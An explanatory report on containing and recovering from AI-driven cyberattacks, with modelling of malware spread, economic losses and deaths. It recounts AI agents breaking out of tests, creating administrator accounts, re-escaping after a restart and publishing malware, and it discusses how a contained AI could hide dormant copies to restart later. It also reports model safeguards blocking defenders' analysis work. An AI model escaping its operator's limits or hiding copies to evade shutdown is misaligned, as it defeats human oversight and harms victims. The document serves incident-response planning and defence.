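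OpenAI took several days in July to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though half of the evidence was on its own computers. Hugging Face had the other half. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials its investigators had found. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised its own agents were the attacker.

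Safety measures in AI models can also slow down defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked some of the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company switched to another model, GLM.

Attribution would be harder for a government, because its response might depend on who or what was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled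 AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could be worse than a delay, because it could add the danger of war while the AI system kept spreading.

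The players thought some measures made sense regardless of the attacker. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start on these while it was still investigating.

In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Companies own most of the relevant equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. Several players wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines, in case the attacker controlled the software. Two groups also discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

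The exercise shows what experienced officials would argue about, but not how long they would take to decide, because the week between its two stages was scripted. Each session lasted two hours, and the designers deliberately emphasised loss of control. How much a week matters also depends on the speed of the attack. If infections doubled daily, ten machines would become 1,280 in a week, and correctly attributing the attack would still be very useful then. If they doubled hourly, the malware would have run out of targets days earlier.

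### Acting before anyone is sure

Responders can save time by acting before they know what is happening, but they risk acting on a false alarm. How fast the damage grows affects that choice. Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that an alert is a real attack, and one more hour of investigation would settle it. Shutting down the affected systems would cost $10 million. A real attack would have done $40 million of damage so far, and that total would double every hour.

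Shutting down now has an expected cost of $10 million plus 20% of $40 million, or $18 million. Waiting costs nothing if the attack isn't real, but there is a 20% chance that it is, which would cost $80 million plus the $10 million shutdown. The expected cost of waiting is therefore also $18 million, so the two choices are equally good.

If the same alert arrives an hour later, a real attack would already have done $80 million of damage. Shutting down immediately then has an expected cost of $26 million, compared with $34 million for waiting. Waiting is now the worse choice, even though the evidence is no stronger than before. If the attack had already run out of targets, waiting would be better again, because shutting down would not prevent any more damage.

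Shutting down a test inside a laboratory does little harm, so OpenAI had little reason to wait for certainty on 27 June. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a national network, where a shutdown over a false alarm could cost billions of dollars and kill some people.

Some participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also noted that an agent may have access to many tools and online services, so isolating one computer might not stop it. Responders would also need to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions for those tools and services.

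Eradication usually takes longest. In July, OpenAI began stopping its tests about five and a half hours after the decisive alert, but took another ten days to find and shut down the last model from the family involved. Its staff rebuilt a whole group of servers and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI had also restarted testing too soon. It took the affected system offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later, but agents were back on the internet within a day.

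### The US agencies' guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

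Several of the practices would shorten the delays that occurred in July. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice to shut down a misbehaving agent automatically and pause similar ones, without waiting for permission. The agencies also want companies to plant "canaries", tripwires that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should plan for shutdowns when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, not just when it raises an alert.

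The agencies also recommend that, before restarting, a company rebuild from versions it knows to be clean, check that its monitors and shutdown controls work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They say senior leaders should approve the restart. If OpenAI had followed this advice after 5 July, it might have found the remaining problems before its agents did. But a replay only tests for the earlier incident, and the agents found a different way out on 8 July.

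The definition of an SI control incident excludes cases where an outsider tricked or sabotaged an agent into misbehaving, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. This is a weakness in an emergency, since responders may be unable to tell in the first hours whether the agent acted on its own. If a company waited to find out which rules apply, it would bring back the delay of working out who was responsible, which automatic shutdown avoids.

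Another objection in the TechRadar article is that the guidance is mainly for the companies running the agents, although the victims in the 2026 incidents were mostly other organisations. One Anthropic model published a malicious software package, which was installed on a security company's system and 14 others. The guidance tells a developer to cancel the credentials it controls. The victims have to find and remove whatever the agent left on their systems, and they can't start until someone tells them it is there.

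## Which harms continue after the AI is stopped?

Stopping an AI system ends some harms at once and does nothing about others. They fall into four groups, according to what keeps them going:

- **Harm that ends with the attacker**, such as an active intrusion or a campaign of manipulation.
- **Lasting damage that doesn't spread**, such as destroyed equipment and erased data.
- **Harm that spreads unaided**, such as infectious diseases and computer worms.
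- **Harm that people carry on**, such as bank runs, panic and military retaliation.

One attack can cause all four kinds of harm. Suppose an AI system breaks into a bank, erases its records, releases a worm and frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Shutting down the system would end only the break-in. Manipulation can also start out depending on the system and then continue without it, because people who believe the system's lie may go on repeating it.

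### Damage that stays but doesn't spread

When an AI system has destroyed a machine, the loss keeps growing until someone replaces it:

total loss = cost of replacement + loss per day × days until replacement

The time it takes to recover erased data depends mostly on backups. A company can restore its files in days or weeks if it has intact backups, but otherwise it may never recover them.

Replacing custom equipment can take far longer than the attack that destroyed it. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for one in 2024 at 80 to 210 weeks. If an attack destroyed one, customers wouldn't necessarily be without power all that time, since operators may have a spare or be able to send electricity by another route.

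Destroying many transformers at once makes the wait for replacements longer. If factories could supply 20 extra a year and an attack destroyed 60, the last customer would wait about three years, even if each transformer took only a few months to build.

### Harm that spreads unaided

For a worm or a disease, the total depends on the reproduction number, R. Suppose an attacker starts 1,000 infections, called seeds, and R is 0.8. The seeds cause 800 new cases, which cause 640, then 512, and so on. The rounds shrink, and their sum is:

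total cases = seeds ÷ (1 − R)

*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives this formula for a single seed. It applies only when R is below 1, and its result is an average that includes the seeds. The last column below is based on an invented figure of five days per round of infection.

| R | Total cases from 1,000 seeds | Rounds until fewer than one new case is expected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
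| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 days |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 31 | 5 months |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 135 | 22 months |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 688 | 9 years |

An outbreak that is certain to die out can therefore still be large and last for years. Small reductions in R also prevent many cases when R is close to 1. For example, reducing it from 0.95 to 0.8 prevents three-quarters of the cases.

The formula also applies when an outbreak starts with R above 1 and responders then bring it below 1. The seeds are then all the cases active when R falls below 1, so a later response means more seeds and more subsequent infections. If 1,000 machines are infectious when responders reduce R to 0.8, about 4,000 more infections should follow.

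An established outbreak with R above 1 keeps growing until someone intervenes or it runs short of people to infect. A new outbreak may die out by chance if the first few cases happen to infect nobody. In a simple model, the probability of this is 1/R for one initial case and (1/R)^n for n initial cases. At R = 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one case has a two-in-three chance of dying out, but one that starts from ten separate cases has less than a 2% chance. An attacker can therefore make dying out by chance very unlikely by starting many infections at once.

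The formula works best for malware and diseases that spread independently, with plenty of targets left and a steady R. Two outbreaks with the same R can carry different risks. *Same R0, Different Risk* models the spread of an antibiotic-resistant bacterium in intensive care, with R at about 0.91. Every chain of infection eventually ends, but the chance that it reaches five new carriers in one round before ending also depends on how unevenly patients pass the bacterium on.

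A fluctuating R is a bigger problem because cases can grow even when R averages less than 1. Suppose R has equal odds of staying at 0.4 or 1.4 for ten rounds, for an average of 0.9. One original case would lead to either almost no new cases in the tenth round or about 29, an average of more than 14. With a constant R of 0.9, the average would be 0.35. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) shows mathematically how this can happen. Responders who see an average slightly below 1 can't assume that the outbreak is under control.

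Nothing spreads in the first two groups, so R is zero and the formula returns only the number of machines the attacker hit.

### Conficker

The Conficker worm shows how long malware can outlast its operators. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. Security companies, researchers and internet authorities formed a group to block the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions.

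The group largely succeeded in cutting the operators off, but it did not clean up the infected machines, which it considered its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the infections for almost six years. In most countries, they peaked around the end of 2010, well after the operators had lost control of most of the machines. The most likely explanation for the peak is that the worm had run out of vulnerable computers.

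Estimates of the peak range from 9 million computers, which Trend Micro gives as an upper figure, to 15 million. Later counts are lower, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Date | Infections | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 5–13 million computers, excluding one newer version | The Rendon Group |
| 2011 | At least 4 million internet addresses | SecurityWeek |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million computers | Asghari and colleagues |
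| 2015 | Over 600,000 internet addresses | Graham Cluley, a security writer |

The number of IP addresses only approximates the number of infected computers. Some internet providers change a customer's address every day, so one computer can be counted several times, while many infected computers in one office may share an address. An estimate for 2019 was still about 500,000, so the clean-up may have slowed, or the counts may not be comparable.

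After the peak, infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate, 5 million infections would take about three and a half years to fall to 1 million, and about 18 years to fall to 1,000. Asghari and colleagues found no visible benefit from national clean-up centres such as Germany's. Some internet providers may have ignored the infections because the worm no longer seemed dangerous.

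Standard epidemic models described the worm poorly over such a long period. They usually assume constant rates of infection and recovery, and the basic one assumes that a cleaned machine can't catch the worm again, but reinfection was a major problem at some companies. Asghari and colleagues instead used a logistic curve for the growth and a fixed percentage decline after the peak.

The Conficker worm kept spreading without its operators, but most of the damage people feared never happened. Its main known use, in April 2009, was to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. A worm that erased disks automatically would have continued to do damage without an operator.

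The remaining infections left computers exposed to other criminals. In late 2014, about 15% of the addresses infected with another program, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from computers changing addresses. Both figures are high, since each program had infected only a small share of internet users.

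Malware can even survive an attempt to remove it from every machine. Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects devices such as routers and video recorders. In late 2023, someone sent out an update designed to replace it with a harmless program. In *MoZombie*, a ten-month study that began in 2025, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022. Although nobody was maintaining it, Mozi was still infecting new devices quickly enough to replace many of those it lost.

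### Dormant copies

The first group is harder to define if the AI system has left inactive copies of itself behind. Its intrusions stop when responders contain it, but they could begin again if a copy restarts. The harm would still depend on the AI, but nobody could be sure that it was gone.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a contained system might hide copies on ordinary consumer devices and restart when the authorities relax their restrictions. The restarted system might also have learned from its failed attempt. The scenario is hypothetical and would require long-term planning and considerable skill. A modern AI system needs far more computing power than a computer worm, so a surviving copy might run very slowly or not at all.

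Removing almost every copy of the AI may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would miss ten on average, and the chance of finding them all is about 0.004%. Even if the chance for each copy were 99.9%, they would find them all only about 37% of the time. If some copies were on neglected home computers, the clean-up could take many years, judging by the Conficker worm.

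Dormant copies that restart can also prolong harm that spreads unaided by releasing new infections. If they released ten a day and each infection caused 0.8 more on average (R = 0.8), there would eventually be about 50 new cases a day for as long as the releases continued. *Endemic infectious states below the epidemic threshold and beyond herd immunity* (2022) describes the same effect in diseases, where infection persists even with R below 1 if new cases arrive from outside before earlier outbreaks have ended.

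Criminal networks have often returned after defenders cut them off. In late 2008, the security company FireEye blocked the operators of Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam, from controlling it for about two weeks. The operators regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to continue. DanaBot resurfaced in November 2025, about six months after an international police operation, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure*. People worked to bring both networks back, and an AI system that had been stopped would need dormant copies or human allies to make a similar return.

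Gruetzemacher notes that the authorities could keep their restrictions indefinitely or replace the networks and computers that might hold copies of the AI. He doubts they would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. After a quiet period, restoring services would be very tempting, even though a dormant AI would also be quiet.

### Harm that people carry on

Panic and retaliation can continue because people respond to each other. A depositor who knows that an AI system started a false rumour about a bank may still withdraw money before other customers do. A government may respond to its rival's mobilisation even after learning that neither country carried out the original attack.

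The branching formula fits this behaviour badly. A single announcement can change what millions of people do at the same moment, so R has no steady value. In a military crisis, a few leaders make the decisions and each can choose to escalate or stop, so an average number of "new cases" would be little help in predicting what they will do.

A false alarm can pass quickly if the correction comes before anyone makes a decision that is hard to reverse. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents that a ballistic missile was approaching. Many people sought shelter, but the agency sent a correction to their phones 38 minutes later, and no military response followed.

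The consequences of the Gulf of Tonkin incident lasted much longer. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. One of the ships had come under a real attack two days earlier. Within hours, the commander at the scene warned that many of the new reports looked doubtful and suggested bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes anyway, and Congress authorised the use of force on 7 August.

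Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack had taken place that night. Congress repealed its authorisation only in 1971, and American troops fought in Vietnam until 1973. The United States was already involved in the conflict, so the war might well have grown without the false report. But doubts about the report didn't stop the escalation, and historians settled the matter only long after the war had ended.

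An AI system could set off a similar sequence if a government blamed a rival state for the AI's attack, as some players did in the RAND exercise. Proof that an AI system was responsible might come too late, or the rival might not believe it. More than a year after the Conficker worm appeared, its author had still not been publicly identified. Some researchers suspected a state, but nobody confirmed it.

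Criminals can also exploit the fear an attack causes, and shutting down the original attacker does not stop them. In 2009, criminals used the publicity about the Conficker worm to sell fake removal tools and steal credit card details.

### What stops each harm

The times below are rough guides based on the examples above and on the incidents in the previous section.

| Type of harm | What stops it | Over what time |
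|---|---|---|
| Active intrusion or manipulation | Shutting down the AI system and cancelling its access | Hours to weeks after detection |
| Renewed attacks by dormant copies | Removing every copy, or replacing the machines that could hold one | Unknown, possibly many years |
| Erased data | Restoring backups | Days to weeks, or never if no copy exists |
| Destroyed custom equipment | Repair or replacement | About 1.5 to 4 years for a large transformer |
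| Worm or disease with R below 1 | Each round of infection is smaller than the last | Months to years, depending on R and the time between rounds |
| Worm with R above 1 | Repairing the flaw, blocking the spread or running out of targets | Minutes for Slammer and about two years for Conficker, with a far longer clean-up |
| Disease with R above 1 | Measures that bring R below 1, or a shortage of people who can catch it | Depends on the disease and the response |
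| Panic or a bank run | A correction or guarantee that people believe | Under an hour to weeks |
| Military retaliation | A decision by the governments involved to stop, or defeat | Days to years |

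## How much could malware cost across the economy?

NotPetya is often called the most damaging cyberattack so far. The table compares it with four other large events. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The fourth event was an accident in which CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers.

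| Event | Reach | Disruption | Estimated loss | Who estimated it | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Most of the spread ended within hours, repairs took longer | Up to $4 billion | Cyence, a risk-modelling firm | Harm to patients |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Total unknown; 49,000 machines at the shipping company Maersk alone | Three to four weeks at many firms | $10 billion | The White House | Unclear whether it covers customers' losses |
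| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | One company that handled about 15 billion transactions a year | Weeks for most services, about nine months for all | $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth, its owner | Losses of hospitals, doctors and pharmacies |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | A corrected update after 78 minutes, most repairs within ten days | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, an insurance firm | Everyone outside the 500 largest US companies, and Microsoft |
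| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | Over 5,000 UK organisations | No production for five weeks | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Losses outside the UK |

These events are hard to rank because the estimates leave out some costs. Parametrix counted only direct losses at very large companies, so the CrowdStrike failure may have cost as much as NotPetya. UnitedHealth reported only its own costs, although 94% of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey said the attack had hurt their finances. UnitedHealth also lent care providers about $9 billion, but most of that was not a loss, because the providers' claims were eventually paid. Cyence's figure for WannaCry is an early, high estimate, and other estimates at the time were in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

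The £1.9 billion figure for Jaguar Land Rover comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber events by their cost and reach. The centre estimates a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. The total includes lost business, disruption to suppliers, and the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Part of the total is a forecast, because the centre made its estimate in October 2025 but did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

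Insurance claims capture even less of the full cost. Cyberwrite, a company that sells cyber-risk models, compared 26 incidents from 2013 to 2025 with nearly 70,000 claims. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports that some victims lost up to 140 times the study's benchmark for the largest claims. That ratio isn't typical, because well-documented incidents tend to be severe. The comparison also comes from a company whose customers include the insurers it is urging to offer more cover.

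### Larger attacks in 2026

The largest attack of 2026 by dollar value appears to be the October theft in which hackers took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance froze $3 billion of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*. The total stolen exceeds the estimates for CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover, but the theft reduced economic output very little.

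The March attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, is closer to what a destructive AI system might do. The attackers remotely wiped the devices on Stryker's corporate network, and the company took 21 days to restore full operations. In October and November, hackers raised the temperature of supermarket refrigerators in at least ten European countries, which ruined food. The attacks in France affected 700 sites. No one has published an estimate of what either case cost the whole economy.

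An attack can reach thousands of organisations and cost each of them little. A breach of Canvas, an online teaching platform, affected around 9,000 educational institutions worldwide, including about 160 British universities and colleges. The attackers took data but interrupted the service only briefly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach*, the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the breach below its lowest category, which starts at a loss of £10 million.

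Attacks may also have become more frequent without any single one breaking the record. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites an insurer's count showing that ransomware gangs named 7,561 organisations on their websites in the first nine months of the year, about 40% more than a year earlier. But reports of data breaches fell in the first half of the year, and both counts miss many incidents.

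### How losses reach customers

The best evidence on indirect losses is *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of NotPetya. Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread worldwide through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies. The study identified eight large listed companies that the malware hit, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, and used a database of business relationships to find 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers.

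The researchers compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similar companies in the same industry and country. In their example, two American firms of similar size make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk, which has a Ukrainian subsidiary, and the other uses a shipping company that NotPetya did not hit. If their profits moved together until 2017 and then diverged, the attack is the likely reason. The comparison is fairly convincing because whether a company's shipping firm had an office in Ukraine should have little to do with how well the company was run.

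The customers' annual operating profit, measured as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the typical company's profit. The researchers calculate that this amounts to a loss of $7.3 billion, about four times the $1.8 billion in costs that the eight companies themselves reported.

The damage fell on customers with only one to four suppliers in the affected industry, which lost 2.9 percentage points. Customers with at least five had no measurable loss. Many customers used their cash reserves and bank credit to keep investing and paying staff. The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers, or on the customers' own customers.

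The ratio of four is uncertain because the estimate of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.6. If the dollar loss changes in proportion, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $0.7 billion to $14 billion, which would put the ratio between 0.4 and nearly 8. MLex, a news service, reported customer losses of $15 billion, presumably from an earlier draft. The method may also overstate the loss to the economy. If a customer lost sales to a company in the comparison group, the gap between them grew by more than the customer lost.

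The ratio also may not hold for other attacks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre attributed the vast majority of the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack to lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers. A company that makes parts for one carmaker can't easily sell them elsewhere, whereas a firm that sells fuel to Maersk has other customers. Multiplying NotPetya's $10 billion by four would be just as unsafe, because that total may already include some customers' losses and the ratio comes from eight very large companies.

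### Modelled worst cases

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute, a research centre in California, estimated the cost of the worst plausible worm attack on the United States. They arrived at $50 billion, according to Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*. That is more than $80 billion in today's prices. They imagined a well-funded attacker, such as a state, whose worm spread through common Windows services and damaged the machines it reached. The calculation has a simple form:

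direct loss = infected machines × (repair + lost working time + expected cost of lost data + expected cost of damaged hardware)

The last two terms are averages, because only some machines would lose valuable data or need new parts. A worm that infected 50 million machines at an average cost of $1,000 each would cause $50 billion in damage. The formula leaves out losses passed on to customers, and it weights every machine equally, although a hospital's main server matters far more than a receptionist's computer.

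In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and its research partners published a larger scenario, called the Bashe attack, in which ransomware spreads by email, infects about 30 million devices within a day and disrupts more than 600,000 companies. The world economy would lose $85–193 billion, depending on the version of the scenario, and insurers would pay $10–27 billion of that. Unlike Weaver and Paxson's figure, this total includes disruption to supply chains. The high figure is about 0.2% of a year's world output and similar to the cost of Hurricane Katrina in today's prices.

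### Why the models exceed the record

Lloyd's worst case is about 19 times the estimate for NotPetya. Most of the difference comes from the number of machines rather than the cost of each one. Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, a loss of about $6,100 per machine. The Bashe scenario implies $2,800 to $6,400 per device. At Maersk's cost per machine, 30 million machines would come to about $184 billion.

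Maersk is only one company, and the average machine at a global shipping line probably matters more than one at a small shop. But the comparison suggests that the main question is whether malware could destroy the data on tens of millions of machines. In the CrowdStrike failure, a single supplier's mistake disabled 8.5 million computers in little over an hour, but it left their data intact, and staff could usually repair a machine in minutes once they reached it.

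Losses could also grow faster than the number of victims, because companies rely on the same specialists. Suppose response teams can restore 1,000 companies a week. If an attack hits 1,000 companies, they are out of action for half a week on average, or 500 company-weeks in total. If it hits 10,000, the average rises to five weeks and the total to 50,000 company-weeks, so ten times as many victims lose a hundred times as much time in total. These numbers are invented, and many companies would restore their systems with their own staff.

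Incident responders are in short supply. In The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, the head of the security company Sygnia says it turned away as many victims on 29 October 2026 as it had between January and June. Several other response firms reported at least 60% more work that month. Those were separate attacks, and one large worm could create a much longer queue of victims.

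### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher with a background in insurance, counted 21 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2024. They cost about $310 billion in total after adjusting for inflation, or an average of roughly $15 billion. A bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. He argues that cyberattacks are easier to reverse than natural disasters, because a company can restore software from a copy but has to rebuild a flooded factory.

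Some of the older figures are doubtful. MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, is usually the costliest event in such lists because a consultancy estimated at the time that it cost about $38 billion. Other experts criticised the firm for not explaining its methods. If the estimate is much too high, the record supports Johansmeyer's argument even more strongly.

Losses have been modest partly because companies use different software, so one flaw rarely affects all of them. Many also keep backups, and software makers can send a fix to millions of machines in hours. Firms also improvise, as Maersk did when it handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand while it rebuilt its network in ten days. Mican, in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, notes that attacks rarely spread from a few organisations to thousands. He works for Moody's, which sells models of such events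 and so has little reason to play down the risk.

Experts have also predicted attacks that never came, such as a wave of severe Russian cyberattacks on Western companies after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* that the absence of this wave had given companies a false sense of security. He points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has already gained access to Western infrastructure. He thinks an attack using that access would reach the Cyber Monitoring Centre's highest category, with damage above £5 billion in the UK.

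The historical record's main weakness is that none of the attackers tried to destroy as much as possible worldwide. NotPetya was built to destroy data, but only in one country. The attackers behind WannaCry wanted ransoms, and a researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the malware checked before it ran. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and states have to consider retaliation. The low losses may therefore reflect the attackers' restraint as much as strong defences.

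An AI system attempting a takeover might not share those motives, but it would still have a reason for restraint if it depended on the same networks and companies. Johansmeyer's history is good evidence about ordinary criminals and spies, but much weaker evidence about an attacker that wanted to cripple its opponents' computers and could protect its own. Such an attacker would still have to get past the varied software and offline backups that limited earlier losses. Without a demonstration that one attack could overcome both, $200 billion is a reasonable figure for a very severe outbreak, but not an upper bound. The Bashe scenario assumes that most victims can eventually recover, and it doesn't model an attacker that keeps returning to disrupt repairs.

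### Deaths

Malware has killed few people relative to its financial cost. The clearest danger is in hospitals, where staff can lose access to patient records, test results and scans. Claire McGlave and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

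That estimate omits younger patients and people who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere. After a 2021 attack on a hospital group in San Diego, emergency departments at two neighbouring hospitals became busier and patients waited longer. Individual deaths are hard to attribute to an attack. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death during a 2024 attack on the laboratory company Synnovis.

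Larger attacks haven't always produced a measurable rise in deaths. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London found no increase in mortality at the infected hospitals, although they called mortality a crude measure of harm. In February 2026, ransomware took the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline for nine days. The centre cancelled outpatient surgery but kept its hospitals and emergency departments open, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

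A national outbreak could be much worse. Suppose malware disabled hospitals with 500,000 patients, about the number in American hospitals on a typical day. If one more in every 100 died, as in the Minnesota study, 5,000 more people already in hospital would die. This estimate could be too high, because the study covered mostly older patients. It could also be too low, because hospitals under attack normally send new patients to neighbours that still work, and in a national outbreak there might be none.

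## What happens when internet, phone and satellite navigation services fail?

Patients can also die because nobody can call an ambulance. Phone and internet networks carry emergency calls, card payments and medical records, while satellite navigation guides ambulances, ships and delivery vans. Many organisations don't know how much they rely on these services. Johnsen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 40 companies and public bodies for *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av satellittbaserte PNT-tjenester*, a study for the Norwegian government. Several of these organisations had assumed that a system worked without satellites and found on closer inspection that it didn't.

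### Why phone networks need satellites

The American GPS satellites and their Russian, European and Chinese counterparts, known together as GNSS, broadcast the time from atomic clocks on board. A receiver calculates its position from how long the signals take to arrive. The same signals give anyone with a cheap receiver a very accurate clock.

Mobile phone masts use the time signal from navigation satellites to stay synchronised, which they must be to hand a moving caller from one mast to another. Grid operators use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant places. Stock exchanges and banks use it to timestamp each trade, so everyone can agree which order came first.

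When the signals stop, equipment falls back on its own internal clock, which slowly drifts. Engineers call this holdover, and how long it lasts depends on the quality of the clock and the type of network. Some mobile networks send and receive on separate frequencies, while others alternate between the two on a single frequency and need much tighter timing. The table simplifies one from 2010 that O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues used in interviews with telecoms experts for *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019).

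| Clock in the mast | Separate frequencies | Shared frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quartz | May degrade within 3 hours, fails within 3 days | May degrade within 3 minutes, fails within 3 hours |
| High-grade quartz | May degrade within 3 days, fails within 3 weeks | May degrade within 3 hours, fails within 3 days |
| Basic rubidium | May degrade within 3 weeks, fails within 3 months | May degrade within 3 hours, fails within 3 days |
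| High-grade rubidium | May degrade within 3 months, fails within 3 years | May degrade within 3 hours, fails within 3 days |

A mast with a good quartz clock can keep working indefinitely if the operator also sends it the time by cable. In 2019, experts consulted by O'Connor and colleagues thought few American masts used a shared frequency, but much of the 5G equipment operators have installed since does.

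Fixed-line networks, power companies and exchanges usually have better clocks or several sources of time. Johnsen and colleagues expect a week without satellite signals to cause no direct losses in Norway's power and financial sectors. They are more worried about false signals, which may go unnoticed because they don't set off the alarms and backup procedures that a missing signal does. An error of a few microseconds can disrupt a power system or confuse the order of trades. In January 2016, some GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, which set off alarms at phone companies for hours and interrupted some of the BBC's digital radio broadcasts.

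### Six outages

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat satellite internet, February 2022 | Russian cyberattack | Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Weeks for many customers | No overall estimate |
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Mistake during an upgrade | Over 12 million customers | 26 hours | C$150 million in credits to customers |
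| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | Russian cyberattack | About 24 million mobile customers | About eight days until full service | About $95 million in lost revenue |
| Optus, Australia, September 2025 | Mistake during a firewall upgrade | About 450 failed emergency calls | About 14 hours | No overall estimate |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Software fault in one region | Thousands of companies worldwide | About 15 hours | $500–650 million for US companies, according to Parametrix |
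| Verizon, United States, January 2026 | Software fault | Mobile customers across the country | About 10 hours | $20 credits to affected customers |

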